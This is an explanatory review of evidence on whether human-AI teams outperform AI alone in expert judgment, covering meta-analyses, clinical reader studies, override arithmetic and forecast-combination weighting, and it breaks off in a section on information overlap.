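# Evidence on whether human-AI teams outperform AI alone in expert judgment

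## How a human-AI team is compared with AI alone

Experts in many fields now make judgments with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). A radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, a judge sees a computed risk score before deciding on bail, and a weather forecaster starts from a computer model's prediction. Usually the AI system advises and the person decides. One common argument for this arrangement, the accuracy case, is that judgments are right more often when a human makes the final decision. Accountability, consent and public trust are separate reasons to leave an expert in charge, and they can hold even where the accuracy case fails.

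Evidence that AI helps experts does not show that a human-AI team outperforms AI alone. An expert may judge more accurately with the system than without it, but less accurately than the system by itself. In that case, giving the expert the final say makes the outcome worse. The expert's improvement may not reflect any skill, since anyone can do better by always following a more accurate adviser. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes that such a result leaves open why a human takes part at all, unless law or ethics calls for one.

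### Augmentation and complementarity

A full comparison has three conditions. In the human-alone condition, an expert judges a set of cases without AI. In the AI-alone condition, researchers score the AI's answers without any human changing them. In the team condition, the final judgment draws on both the expert and the AI. This can be arranged in many ways. For example, the expert may see the AI's answer from the start or only after committing to their own. A result for one arrangement may not hold for another.

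*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where the team does better than the human alone, from complementarity, or "synergy" in the paper's terms, where it does better than both the human alone and AI alone. In the experiments the paper reviews, the average team beat the human but not the better of the human and the AI. If H, A and T are the shares of cases that the human, the AI and the team get right, augmentation requires T > H, and complementarity requires T to exceed the larger of H and A. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) writes complementarity as two separate conditions, T > H and T > A, so it is easy to see which one a team fails.

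A team can show augmentation without complementarity, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that an expert alone gets 800 of 1,000 cases right (80%), AI alone gets 900 right (90%), and the two together get 860 right (86%). The team makes 60 fewer errors than the expert alone, so there is augmentation, but 40 more than AI alone, so there is no complementarity. A researcher who reports only the augmentation is reporting something true, but a reader could easily take it as support for the accuracy case, which these figures contradict.

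When AI alone is more accurate than the human, any team that beats the AI also beats the human, so the only condition left to check is whether the team is more accurate than the AI (T > A). When the human is more accurate than the AI, accuracy is already a reason not to use AI alone, and the open question is whether the expert should consult the AI at all.

Some researchers think the comparison with AI alone doesn't always matter. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, where the team outperforms the human alone, as a useful measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams mean complementarity, where the team outperforms both the human and the AI, since otherwise they would use the better of the two. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* goes further and argues that the relevant question for clinical practice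 is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, because regulators require human oversight and AI systems in clinics serve as decision support. This is reasonable for a hospital that has to keep a physician in charge anyway. But the comparison can't show that keeping a physician improves accuracy over AI alone, because it takes the physician's presence for granted.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) describe several limits of complementarity as a measure in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor system can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. It ignores the size of the gain and the time the expert spent, and an average gain may hide losses for some groups of patients. No team can achieve it with a perfect AI system, because there are no errors to correct.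 Researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so it does not directly help an expert decide whether to trust the system in a particular case.

### Measures of accuracy

The share of correct answers is the simplest measure, but it can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a radiologist flags 90 of them and 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the radiologist flags, is 90%. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the radiologist clears, is 720 of 900, or 80%. The radiologist is right about 810 patients, or 81%. Someone who cleared every patient without looking would be right about 900, or 90%, but would miss every cancer.

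Many AI systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a warning. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the rate of false alarms (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. This number is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

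If a team catches more cancers than the software alone but also raises more false alarms, human judgment may have added nothing, because lowering the software's threshold might have had the same effect. Researchers can deal with this by comparing sensitivity at equal specificity, or by deciding how many false alarms one extra cancer is worth. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids the choice of a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would use. For software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends a summary of the ROC curve for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Those two should be based on a definite decision, such as whether to call the patient back.

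### What a fair comparison needs

The team, the human alone and the AI alone should all judge the same cases. If the team judges one month's patients and the AI another's, a difference in difficulty will look like a difference in skill. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, point out that once an organisation has put a team to work, it observes only the team's results, not how the human or the AI would have done the same task alone. Someone has to run those two alternatives deliberately, and each run takes expert time or computing power.

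Overall accuracy percentages for the human, the AI and the team are also less informative than their answers to each case. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers have to record the human's answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, together with the correct one. Each of the first three can be right or wrong, and Campagner and colleagues list all eight combinations. For example, an expert who was right may accept wrong advice, or one who was wrong may reject correct advice. How often each combination occurs determines whether the team outperforms the better of the two working alone.

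Readers who know that AI advice will follow may put less effort into their own first answer, which makes the advice look more useful than it is. The FDA suggests withholding the advice on a random selection of cases and telling readers which cases these are only after they have given their first answer.

The conditions being compared should also use the same information. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a review of AI in lung cancer care, warns that claims of AI matching or beating clinicians often come from small studies in which the readers lacked earlier scans or clinical details. Such studies understate what the human can do, and probably what the team can do. A study can also overstate the team's advantage by giving the expert the patient's history and the software only the image. The team may then beat AI alone because of the history, and a system with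 the same history might close the gap. Some information is hard to feed into any system, such as how a patient moves on entering the room. The human contribution is real in those cases, but researchers should still identify that information as the source of the gain.

The reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct, should be independent of both the human and the AI. It may be a biopsy result, a later examination or the verdict of an expert panel. If panel members see the AI's output before they decide, they may drift towards it, which inflates the score for AI alone. If the experts being tested also sit on the panel, the error favours the human. The FDA therefore advises that clinicians whose performance is being measured should not set the standard. Under *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedics,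 researchers should state whether the people who interpreted the reference standard knew the AI's output.

If an independent panel of experts decides the correct answers, the AI is marked wrong whenever it is right and the panel is wrong, so the comparison can understate the accuracy of an AI that is better than the experts. Biopsies reduce this problem, but doctors mostly take them from patients who already look suspicious, so a cancer that everybody missed may never be counted. This is called verification bias. A similar problem occurs in court, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

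The AI-alone arm belongs in the study plan from the start. Researchers who add it after seeing the data can choose the threshold or the subset of cases that makes the software look good or bad. The FDA asks for the endpoints and the statistical analysis in advance, which removes most of that freedom. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting the AI's own accuracy, which includes items on the data and how researchers evaluated the system.

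Planning ahead also matters for the size of the study, because a study just large enough to show augmentation can be far too small to show complementarity. In Khosravi and Huo's analysis, the number of cases a comparison needs grows with its variance (roughly, how much the difference between the two scores changes from case to case) divided by the square of the lead. If the team in the invented example had reached 92%, it would have led the expert by 12 points and AI alone by 2. If both comparisons have the same variance, confirming the 2-point lead takes 36 times as many cases.

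Many studies have no AI-alone arm and compare only assisted with unassisted experts. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed research from 2015 to 2025 and found 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, of which only 36 also reported how the AI performed by itself. US rules encourage this design by requiring makers of medical image analysers to show that the device "improves reader performance", and the usual control arm is a clinician reading without it. Makers may also assess the software's standalone performance, but the required test is one of augmentation, meaning whether the device helps the reader.

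A trial with only two arms, experts alone and experts using AI, cannot show whether the experts made the AI's answers more or less accurate. With the invented figures, such a trial would report a rise from 80% to 86% and would look like a success for collaboration, even though experts who accepted every AI answer would have reached 90%.

### Types of study

Much of the evidence from medical imaging comes from reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images, usually with and without AI. In the most thorough design, every reader judges every case both with and without AI. Readers first judge half of the cases with AI and the other half without, then swap after a break. The FDA recommends a break of at least four weeks so that readers forget the images. Researchers can easily score AI alone on the same set. The weakness of these studies is their artificial setting. Researchers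 often add extra cases of disease because a natural sample would contain few, and readers who notice this may change how readily they flag something. Readers also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers.

A vignette is a written patient case used as a test. Researchers can give the same vignette to a physician and a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, so that both work from identical facts. But vignettes don't test a large part of a physician's work, which is picking out the relevant findings and putting them into words, because the person who wrote the case has already done it.

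In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to get AI support or not, and can follow what happens to real patients. When a disease is rare, such a trial may need an impractically large number of patients. An AI-alone group is also difficult to arrange, since it would mean acting on the software's answer with no clinician able to change it. Researchers can instead run the software silently on the same patients and score its answers later. This measures the software's accuracy, but doesn't show what would have happened to the patients if anyone had acted on its answers.

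## What reviews of many studies find

A single experiment shows how one group of people worked with one AI system on one task. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and examines which features of the experiments are associated with better or worse results. The most useful meta-analysis for the accuracy case is limited to experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team.

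### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues applied that rule in their 2024 meta-analysis. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers they kept. Of 5,126 papers, 74 reported all three conditions with enough statistics to compare them. These papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of the AI or measured several outcomes, yielding 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement that people defend on grounds of accuracy.

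The experiments measured performance on different scales, such as the share of correct answers or the time a task took. To average the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. For example, if people get 60% of cases right alone and 66% with AI, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the team's g against humans is about 6/10, or 0.6. If AI alone gets 68% right, the team's g against the AI is about -0.2.

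By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These values do not translate directly into errors avoided, because g is measured in standard deviations. A team that trails the AI by 2 percentage points has a g of -0.2 if the standard deviation is 10 points, but -0.5 if it is 4.

The table gives the main averages from the meta-analysis. The 95% interval is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data.

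| Comparison | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | 370 | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| Team against AI alone | 370 | +0.30 | -0.03 to 0.62 |
| Team against the better of the two, human stronger | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Team against the better of the two, AI stronger | 249 | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |
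| Team against the better of the two, decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 | -0.44 to -0.10 |
| Team against the better of the two, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | -0.09 to 0.48 |

The experiments therefore show augmentation on average, but not complementarity. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. This figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed a gain over humans alone. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of human or AI alone.

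The figure of -0.23 compares teams with whichever was stronger, the human or the AI, and in about a third of the comparisons that was the human. Against AI alone, teams were ahead by 0.30 on average, though the interval includes zero. That average combines a large advantage for teams where the AI was weaker than the human with a disadvantage where the AI was stronger.

Human-AI teams were more accurate than AI alone in 165 (52%) of 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. They were more accurate than the better of the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%). Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

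### Who was stronger alone

When AI alone was more accurate than the human, people with AI did much better on average than people without it (g = 0.74), but worse than the AI by itself (g = -0.54).

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people alone were less accurate than the AI, at 55%, and the team got 69% right, which was also below the AI. On the birds, people alone were more accurate than the AI, at 81%, and the team got 90% right, which was better than either alone.

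Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can recognise a wrong label, but someone who is nearly guessing about hotel reviews has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. Thomas Malone, one of the three authors, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis did not measure how well people judged the AI's advice.

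The split does not establish that a stronger AI causes the team to lose. No one randomly assigned experiments to have a stronger human or a stronger AI, so the two groups of experiments may differ in other ways. For example, the hotel task used text and had two possible answers, while the bird task used photographs and had many. People may find it easier to check a suggested bird against a photograph than to check a verdict on a review, however accurate they are on their own.

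Part of the pattern also follows from giving the person the final decision. If a person who ignores all advice is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the team scores 80%, the same as the better of the two. If the accuracies are reversed, the team scores 70%, 10 points below the AI, even though the person is no worse at judging advice. Ignoring advice cannot explain the gains where humans were stronger, because a person who ignores the AI gains nothing from it. To produce those gains, people must have used some of the AI's correct answers without accepting too many of its wrong ones.

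A person can in principle improve on a much more accurate AI if they correct more errors than they introduce. Campagner and colleagues show mathematically that complementarity depends on each side's ability to correct the other. Relative accuracy is therefore a useful warning about how a team may perform, but it does not determine the result in any particular field.

### Decisions and content creation

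Most expert judgments count as decision tasks in the meta-analysis, in which a person chooses among fixed options or gives a number. Creation tasks require open-ended work, such as writing a text or making an image. On average, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone on decision tasks, and somewhat better on creation tasks. The average gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is larger than chance would easily explain.

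Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI than decisions do. A person can supply the idea for an image and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, so the person mainly chose between two complete answers.

Results also varied by type of decision task. The average g for teams, compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, was -0.53 for yes-or-no answers and -0.81 for numerical estimates. For choices among several categories it was +0.11, with an interval that includes zero. Many of the judgments in this debate are of the first two kinds, such as whether a scan shows cancer or how likely a defendant is to return for trial. However, these averages come from different experiments, so the answer format may not have caused the difference.

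Having the AI explain its answers and having it display its confidence are two popular remedies, but neither had a detectable effect on complementarity.

### Reviews of clinical studies

The 2024 meta-analysis covers many kinds of work, so it is a weak guide to medicine. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies and similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones.

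Liu and colleagues also compared simultaneous reading, where clinicians see the case and the AI's output together, with sequential reading, where they judge the case before seeing the output. Simultaneous reading brought larger benefits, even though an independent first judgment could protect clinicians from being misled by the AI. One possible explanation is that clinicians who see the AI's answer at the start follow it more often, which raises their accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are.

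The result may also depend on which system is used and which studies are compared. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians using a customised language model, tested the AI as a first and as a second opinion. Diagnostic scores were 3 percentage points higher when the AI gave the first opinion, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers had much less evidence on language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 28, 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians using a language model with clinicians working without one. Only two contributed to the average for diagnostic accuracy, in which clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without. The 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74 times, so the result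 is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain in accuracy.

Two studies that scored diagnosis and patient management together gave a clearer average gain over clinicians without AI, 4.9 percentage points with an interval from 0.7 to 9.1. That interval is for the average across studies. Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, and it ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with a language model did not always outperform it.

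*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled results from studies of AI alone, readers with AI and readers without AI. AI alone detected 89% of fractures and correctly cleared 92% of patients without one. Readers with AI did almost the same, at 88% and 93%, while readers without AI reached 83% and 93%. But only three studies tested readers with AI, and they were not the same set of studies that tested AI alone, so differences between patients could hide a real advantage for either one.

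Strong and colleagues found that healthcare studies define effectiveness inconsistently, so clinical reviews also have to combine outcomes that measure different things. A faster reading and a more accurate one may both count as improvements, but only the second supports the claim that human-AI teams improve accuracy.

### How far the averages apply

Comparing a team with the better of the human and the AI is a demanding test, because researchers identify the better one from the results, while in practice someone would have to know it in advance. Luck can also raise the higher score. Suppose a person and an AI system would each get 80% right in the long run, and each judges 15 cases. The higher of their two scores will average about 86%, so a team that is also right 80% of the time will appear to do worse. Averaging over many participants reduces the luck in the human score, but a small set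 of cases can still favour one side, and some experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used as few as 15 images. This luck probably exaggerates some of the teams' losses, but it is unlikely to account for the large deficit where the AI was clearly stronger.

Many participants were not experts. Of the 370 effect sizes, 164 came from online workers hired for small tasks. When these workers teamed with AI, the average g was -0.29 relative to the better of the human or AI alone. For everyone else, including students and doctors, the average was -0.14 and the confidence interval included zero. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so the meta-analysis gives no firm estimate of what experienced professionals lose or gain by working with AI.

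Another 65 effect sizes came from experiments with simulated AI, in which researchers produced the advice themselves and presented it as a system's output. People may find invented errors easier or harder to spot than real ones. But these experiments do not explain the overall loss, because their average effect (-0.15) was no worse than that of the whole set. The largest losses came with simple statistical models (-0.59), while deep learning systems, which use neural networks with many layers, averaged close to zero (-0.02).

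Results also varied widely. About 98% of the variation between effect sizes reflects something other than sampling error. The variance that Vaccaro and colleagues report suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of -0.23. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly -2.4 and +1.9. A hospital or court cannot tell from the average whether its own team will beat AI alone, and would have to test the arrangement it plans to use.

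The age of the evidence is also a problem. The search for the 2024 meta-analysis ended in June 2023, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that its averages may not describe work with current systems. Results showed some sign of improvement over time. The average g for teams against the better of humans alone or AI alone rose from -0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023, although the last figure is compatible with zero.

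Newer experiments do not continue that rise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The October 2026 results are close to the earlier ones. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of humans alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after outlying experiments were removed. The second comparison uses only 54 of 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models older than those available in late 2026.

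The newer data do not clearly reproduce the gain that the 2024 meta-analysis found where the human was stronger than the AI. Complementarity in those cases requires the team to beat the human alone, but teams did so by a wide margin only where the AI was stronger.

These averages may miss the errors that matter most. A referee of an early version of the 2024 paper, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected that people keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions because they fear rare failures and unusual cases. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human may be worth keeping for this reason even where the AI is more accurate on average, and they recommend measures that weight each error by how serious it is. To justify keeping a human on these grounds, researchers would have to show that people catch the AI's rare, serious errors without introducing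 as many of their own. Most experiments are too small to show this. If an AI system makes a disastrous error in one case out of 1,000, a test with 500 images has about a 40% chance of including at least one.

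## When combining two judgments can beat the better one

On a yes-or-no question, a human can improve on a more accurate AI only by rejecting its answer when it is wrong. On a numerical estimate, such as tomorrow's temperature, the human can also help by being wrong in the opposite direction, because the two errors then partly cancel. In both cases, the human has less room to help as the AI becomes more accurate.

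### Overrides in yes-or-no judgments

An override is a final decision in which the human rejects the AI's answer. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer corrects it, while overriding a right answer introduces an error. The team therefore gets more answers right than AI alone exactly when the human overrides more wrong answers than right ones.

Campagner and colleagues base their proof on this count. They assume that when the human and the AI agree, the team keeps their shared answer, so only disagreements can change the result. If the AI alone is more accurate than the human, the team achieves complementarity if and only if good overrides outnumber bad ones. If the human is more accurate, the team has to beat the human, so the human's switches to the AI's answer must correct more errors than they introduce.

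The table compares two AIs, one right 90% of the time and the other 97%, across 1,000 hypothetical cases in which an expert alone is right 80% of the time. The expert's and the AI's errors are assumed to be independent, meaning that the expert is wrong equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

| Cases out of 1,000 | AI 90% right | AI 97% right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 776 |
| Only the human right | 80 | 24 |
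| Only the AI right | 180 | 194 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Good overrides if the human catches half | 40 of 80 | 12 of 24 |
| Bad overrides at which the team only equals AI alone | 40 of 180 (22%) | 12 of 194 (6%) |

With the 90% AI, the expert can correct an error in 80 cases and introduce one in 180. An expert who catches half of the 80 errors corrects 40. If the same expert wrongly overrides the AI in 22% of the 180 cases, this introduces about 40 errors, and the team is no better than AI alone. With the 97% AI, the expert can correct only 24 errors, so an expert who catches half of them breaks even at a wrong-override rate of about 6%.

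The expert is equally skilled in both columns but has to be much more selective to improve on the better AI. When the expert and the weaker AI disagree, the expert must be more than 2.25 times as likely to reject the AI's answer when it is wrong as when it is right. With the 97% AI, the ratio must exceed 8. The gain from choosing perfectly between the two answers also falls, from 80 cases to 24.

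The AI's lead over the expert always equals the number of cases only the AI gets right minus the number only the expert gets right. In the example, that is 180 minus 80, or 100 cases. An expert who can't tell when the AI is wrong, and so overrides it at the same rate in both kinds of disagreement, will therefore always lower the accuracy of a better AI.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of a justified override in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Campagner and colleagues use the term "broken leg" for cases in which the human is right and the AI wrong. But experts also see exceptions where there are none, and a more accurate AI is right in more cases, which gives them more chances to make that mistake.

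### Errors that the human and the AI share

Errors are rarely independent. A blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and software, so the two may be wrong together more often than they would be by chance. Error correlation measures this tendency. For right-or-wrong answers, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the covariance, which is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations of the two sets of errors gives a correlation between -1 and 1.

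In the example with the 90% AI, the expert and the AI would share 20 errors if their errors were independent. If they share 50 instead, the correlation is 0.25. The expert can then correct only 50 of the AI's 100 errors, and there are 150 cases where only the AI is right. An expert who catches half of the 50 beats the AI only by wrongly overriding it in fewer than 17% of the 150, compared with 22% when errors are independent. If the expert is wrong in all 100 cases where the AI is wrong, choosing between their two answers can never improve on the AI.

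Even if the expert and the AI never made errors on the same case, the limit on bad overrides would rise only from 22% to 25%, because the AI would still be right in 100 more cases than the expert. A low error correlation therefore can't make up for poor judgment about when to override the AI.

The AI's advice can also change the correlation between its errors and the expert's. An expert who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its mistakes, so the expert's unaided errors may not predict the errors they make with help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measures human accuracy separately on the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong, because assistance can raise accuracy on one set and lower it on the other.

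### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven datasets in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows percentages calculated from the counts in the paper. "Human alone" is the clinicians' first answer. The last two columns cover only cases in which either the clinician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both, and show how often clinicians rejected the AI's advice in their final decision.

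| Task | Cases | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 12 | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 504 | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
| Ulcerative colitis on video | 30 | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Small bowel inflammation on video | 30 | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
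| Knee lesions on MRI | 120 | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 30 | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 20 | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |

In the first three datasets, the team beat the better of clinicians alone and AI alone by about 9, 3 and 1.6 percentage points. In all three, the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI, although on the X-rays they led by only 3 judgments out of 288. In the four datasets where the team did not beat the better of the two, AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, and bad overrides outnumbered good ones. On the knee scans, for example, clinicians made 202 good overrides and 238 bad ones.

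Judging by the counts from Campagner and colleagues, this failure occurred mainly because clinicians rejected too much correct advice. In the four failures, clinicians whose first answer was right rejected wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, more often than in the successful colorectal team. But the clinicians also rejected 59% to 84% of the correct advice, so they would have done better by deferring more. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failure a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much more accurate AI can weaken human correction because people rely on it too much.

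Of the three successes, the colorectal dataset provides the strongest evidence. It has 504 video clips, a real AI system and 21 endoscopists, who rejected wrong advice almost three times as often as right advice. The largest gain, 9 percentage points on the X-rays, comes from only 12 images. Each image accounts for about 8 points of the score, so one or two unusual images could explain much of the gain.

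In the colitis dataset, more than half of the net gain over the clinicians alone came from cases in which the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong, and the clinician then changed theirs. Choosing between the two answers cannot produce a gain in these cases. The clinicians may have improved because they took a second look, which they could have done without AI.

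Five of the seven AI systems were simulated. Both datasets with a real system showed complementarity, but in both the AI was no more accurate than the clinicians. The seven results therefore don't show whether clinicians can improve on a real system that is clearly better than they are.

### Weighting numerical estimates

If the true value is 50, the AI's estimate is 46 and the human's is 56, then their average of 51 is closer than either. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proves that a team that always adopts one member's answer can at best match an ideal chooser who picks the better answer in every case, whereas a team that blends numbers can do better. This ideal chooser is a stricter standard than the usual one for complementarity.

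The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed how to choose the best blend in a 1969 paper on forecasts of airline passenger numbers, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). Their method assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. Let h be the standard deviation of the human's errors, a that of the AI's errors, and r the correlation between the two. The weight on the human's estimate that gives the smallest average squared error is

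w = (a² - rah) / (a² + h² - 2rah)

and the AI's estimate gets the remaining weight, 1 - w. The bottom of the fraction is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, which is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The sign of the weight therefore depends on the top, and the human deserves positive weight only if r is below a/h. This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because a gets smaller while h stays the same.

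The table shows what happens when the human's typical error is 10, the error correlation is 0.5 and the AI gets better.

| AI's error (a) | Best weight on the human | Team error at the best weight | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 5.96 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

When the AI's typical error is 8, the best blend reduces it to 7.6, and even a plain average of the two estimates is slightly better than AI alone. When the AI's error is 6, including the human's estimate still helps, but the gain is too small to matter in most uses. When the AI's error is 5, the best blend gives the human's estimate no weight, and a plain average raises the error to 6.6. If the errors were uncorrelated in this last case, the best blend would give the human's estimate a weight of 0.2 and reduce the error from 5 to 4.5.

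An expert who adjusts an AI's number by feel is also choosing how much weight to give their own judgment, and can easily give it too much. When the AI's error is 8, any weight on the human up to 0.57 improves on AI alone. When the error is 6, any weight above 0.16 makes the estimate worse than AI alone. So an expert who was right to move an older system's estimate halfway towards their own, when its error was 8, will make the estimate worse by doing the same with a newer system whose error is 6.

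If the AI's error falls below 5, the best weight on the human's estimate becomes negative. The two share a source of error, but the human's errors are much larger, so a human estimate far above the AI's is a sign that both are too high. A statistician could correct for this by moving the AI's estimate away from the human's. The human's judgment would still be useful as data, but that is little reason to give the human the final say.

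The formula also needs a, h and r, which someone has to estimate from past cases with known outcomes. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that errors in the estimated weights make the blend worse, which helps explain why plain averages often beat supposedly optimal blends. In the example where the AI's error is 8, a plain average beats the formula if the estimated weight typically misses the best one by more than about 0.21. If it typically misses by more than about 0.29, AI alone also beats the formula. These limits assume that the misses are unrelated to the forecasts.

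In theory, numerical estimates therefore offer more room for a combined judgment to beat the better of the two, but people do not seem to use it. Teams in the 2024 meta-analysis did even worse on numerical estimates than on yes-or-no answers.

### Less accurate humans who add accuracy

Combining a person's judgment with that of a more accurate AI can improve on the AI alone if their errors are different enough. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees and asked 145 people and five image-recognition systems to sort them into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, from two people, two machines or one of each, taking into account each member's confidence.

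The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgments and a machine's, compared with about 0.7 between two people's and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines'. Because of this lower correlation, a person and a machine could do better than two machines even when each machine was more accurate than the person. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that the mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

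The benefit appeared only when the person and the machine had fairly similar accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues calculate that with lower correlations, the mixed pair could win despite a larger accuracy gap, but that even a correlation of zero would still leave a limit on the gap. On the most distorted images, adding people's ratings of low, medium or high confidence raised the mixed pairs' accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%.

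Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found a similar benefit on a task that requires expert knowledge. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models were given two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The language models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a neuroscientist's answer improved every combination of models. The formula for combining answers weighted each one by confidence. Without that weighting, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams of language models.

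Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models and used test items on which the gap between models and experts was smaller, because a far superior AI might leave the human nothing to add. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the size of the benefit is weak evidence of what humans would add to the much stronger models of late 2026. In both experiments, a formula made the final decision, weighting each member's judgment based on cases with known answers. The results show that human judgments contained useful information, but not that a human with the final say would have used it well.

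### Overlapping information and double-counting

A person who combines their own judgment with an AI's has to work out how much of the AI's advice is new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people get this wrong. In the model, the human and the AI each see some of many small pieces of evidence about an unknown quantity. The information overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

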